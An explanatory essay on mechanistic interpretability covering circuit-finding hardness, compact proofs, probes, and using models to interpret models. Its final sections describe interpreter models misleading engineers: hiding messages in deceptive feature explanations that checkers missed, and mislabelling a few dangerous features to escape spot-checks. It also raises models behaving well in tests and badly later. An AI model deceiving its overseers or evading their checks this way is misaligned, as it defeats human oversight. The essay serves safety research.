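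The hardness results are worst-case results, meaning that no fast method will work on every network, assuming that NP-hard problems really are hard. They concern multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of language models. Trained networks might be much easier, because training could give them an orderly structure that a search can use. People routinely solve large examples of other NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, because the examples that come up in practice aren't the worst ones.

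Adolfi and colleagues think experience with real networks fits their results, since current methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another and produce circuits that don't behave like the model. This is some evidence that the problem is hard, but poor methods could fail in the same ways on an easy problem.

### Short proofs and tight guarantees

Researchers also need a way to tell how good an explanation of a network is. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to use that understanding to prove that it performs well, with less effort than testing it on every possible input.

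Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a list. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64, and for a language model the method is hopeless.

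A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is to attend mainly to the largest number and copy it to the output. The prover can check separately that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones and that the network copies each number correctly. Each check involves a table of 64 × 64, or 4,096, entries, which is much less work than 16.8 million runs. But attention to the smaller numbers interferes slightly with the copying. To allow for this without examining every list, the prover assumes the worst case for whatever hasn't been examined. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore lower than the network's real accuracy.

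Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and seemed to require more understanding of the network. The guarantees were tighter when that understanding matched the network more closely.

The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose a network has 10,000 unexplained effects, each of which shifts a score up or down by 0.001. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total shift is around 0.1. But a proof that uses no information about the directions has to allow for all the effects pushing the same way, for a total of 10. Unexplained effects that hardly change the network's behaviour can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

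Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross later used the method to judge rival explanations. Their networks had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from any of the earlier published explanations of how such networks do this. With their own explanation, they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time that testing every case would have taken. Their explanation was better than the older ones, but they couldn't use it to guarantee that accuracy for the remaining networks.

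Unlike the hardness of finding circuits, this trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee is an observation from toy networks. Researchers haven't proved that it holds for all networks, or ruled out a short, tight proof for a large one. Each guarantee is still certain, because the proof makes worst-case assumptions about whatever it leaves out.

### Complete or partial understanding

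Researchers disagree about what to aim for, and some want to reverse-engineer networks completely. Lindsey and colleagues aim to reverse-engineer models so that people can judge whether a model is fit for its purpose.

A complete account is most useful for answering questions about what a network doesn't contain. The engineer can show that a model represents Texas by finding one feature, but to show that it has no hidden tendency to deceive its users, she has to rule out every place where one could be. If she has explained 80% of what the model does, the tendency could be in the other 20%. Tests of behaviour are also incomplete, since a model could behave well in every test and badly later.

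But a complete account that had to list 30 million features and all their connections might help her little more than the weights did. A complete account helps a person only if most of the network's detail follows from something short, as it does for a microprocessor. Nobody knows whether this is true of language models. Even for addition, one of the simplest things Claude does, the researchers found a collection of rough rules working in parallel rather than a single procedure.

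Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards partial understanding. In March 2025 it reported testing whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A much simpler tool, the linear probe, did better. It takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples, and gives a positive result if the sum is high enough. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders as a result. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team argued that researchers should start from specific safety problems, use the simplest method that works, and measure their progress on tasks with a clear result.

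On this view the engineer wants one bit of information, like the neuroscientist who wants to know whether the man speaks Portuguese. Unlike the neuroscientist, the engineer can collect thousands of labelled examples from the system she is studying, which is why a probe can find a rule for reading off the answer.

Probes find only what someone has thought to look for. A probe may also learn the wrong thing. If all the harmful prompts in its training examples are rude, it may detect rudeness instead of harm. And even if activations contain the information that a prompt is harmful, the model may not use it. These problems are manageable when people know what they are worried about, so partial methods like probes suit known dangers. The problems are much worse when the danger is unknown, so the case for completeness is strongest there.

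### Models that interpret models

People could also give the work to other AI systems. A person who spent one minute on each of Haiku's 30 million features, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need 250 years to finish. Thousands of copies of a language model could do it in days, and could follow connections that no person would have the patience to trace.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts from the explanation alone. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, where 1 means a perfect prediction. In 2025, when models were far more capable, Ameisen and colleagues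 still generally found human labels more reliable than those from their automated system.

Researchers also misread one of Claude's arithmetic features. It responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they took it to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that tended to follow it. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and nobody can test a feature related to refusing harmful requests on every possible input.

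The main objection to automated interpretation is that people would have to trust the interpreter. An engineer who doesn't understand the model she is studying presumably doesn't understand the model that explains it to her either, and using a third model to explain the second raises the same problem again. The interpreter might make mistakes she can't recognise, or it might mislead her. In 2025 Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that language models could hide information for other models in deceptive explanations of features, and that the models checking the explanations didn't detect the deception.

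The standard reply is that she needn't trust the interpreter, because she can check its claims by intervening. If the claim is that a group of features represents Texas, she can replace them with the features for California and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. Many of the problems that Adolfi and colleagues studied also have solutions that are easier to check than to find. For example, a small circuit for a given input can be very hard to find, but checking it takes one run.

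In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues used interventions to test explanations of neurons written by GPT-4. They found that even those with the highest confidence were often wrong and had little or no bearing on what the neurons caused.

But how much an intervention shows depends on its design. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before measuring the effects, so that they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. They also warn that some of their checks were bound to succeed because of how the method works, and they rely most on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest, which made their test easier to pass.

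The reply is weaker against an interpreter that leaves things out. Suppose it labels 30 million features and gets 1% of them wrong. If the engineer tests 1,000 features at random, she will find about ten errors and know not to rely on the labels. Now suppose it mislabels only 30 features, giving them harmless-sounding labels to conceal something dangerous. With the same 1,000 tests, she would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding any of them. She could improve her chances by testing the features that matter most to the model's behaviour, but choosing them requires knowing which behaviour to worry about.

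A proof would be a better safeguard than a sample, because a simple program can check every step. Even an untrusted interpreter could therefore study a network and supply a compact proof about it. So far, people have written such proofs only for tiny networks and properties that are easy to state, such as picking the largest number in a list. Nobody has yet defined, in terms of weights and activations, what it would mean for a model not to deceive its users.
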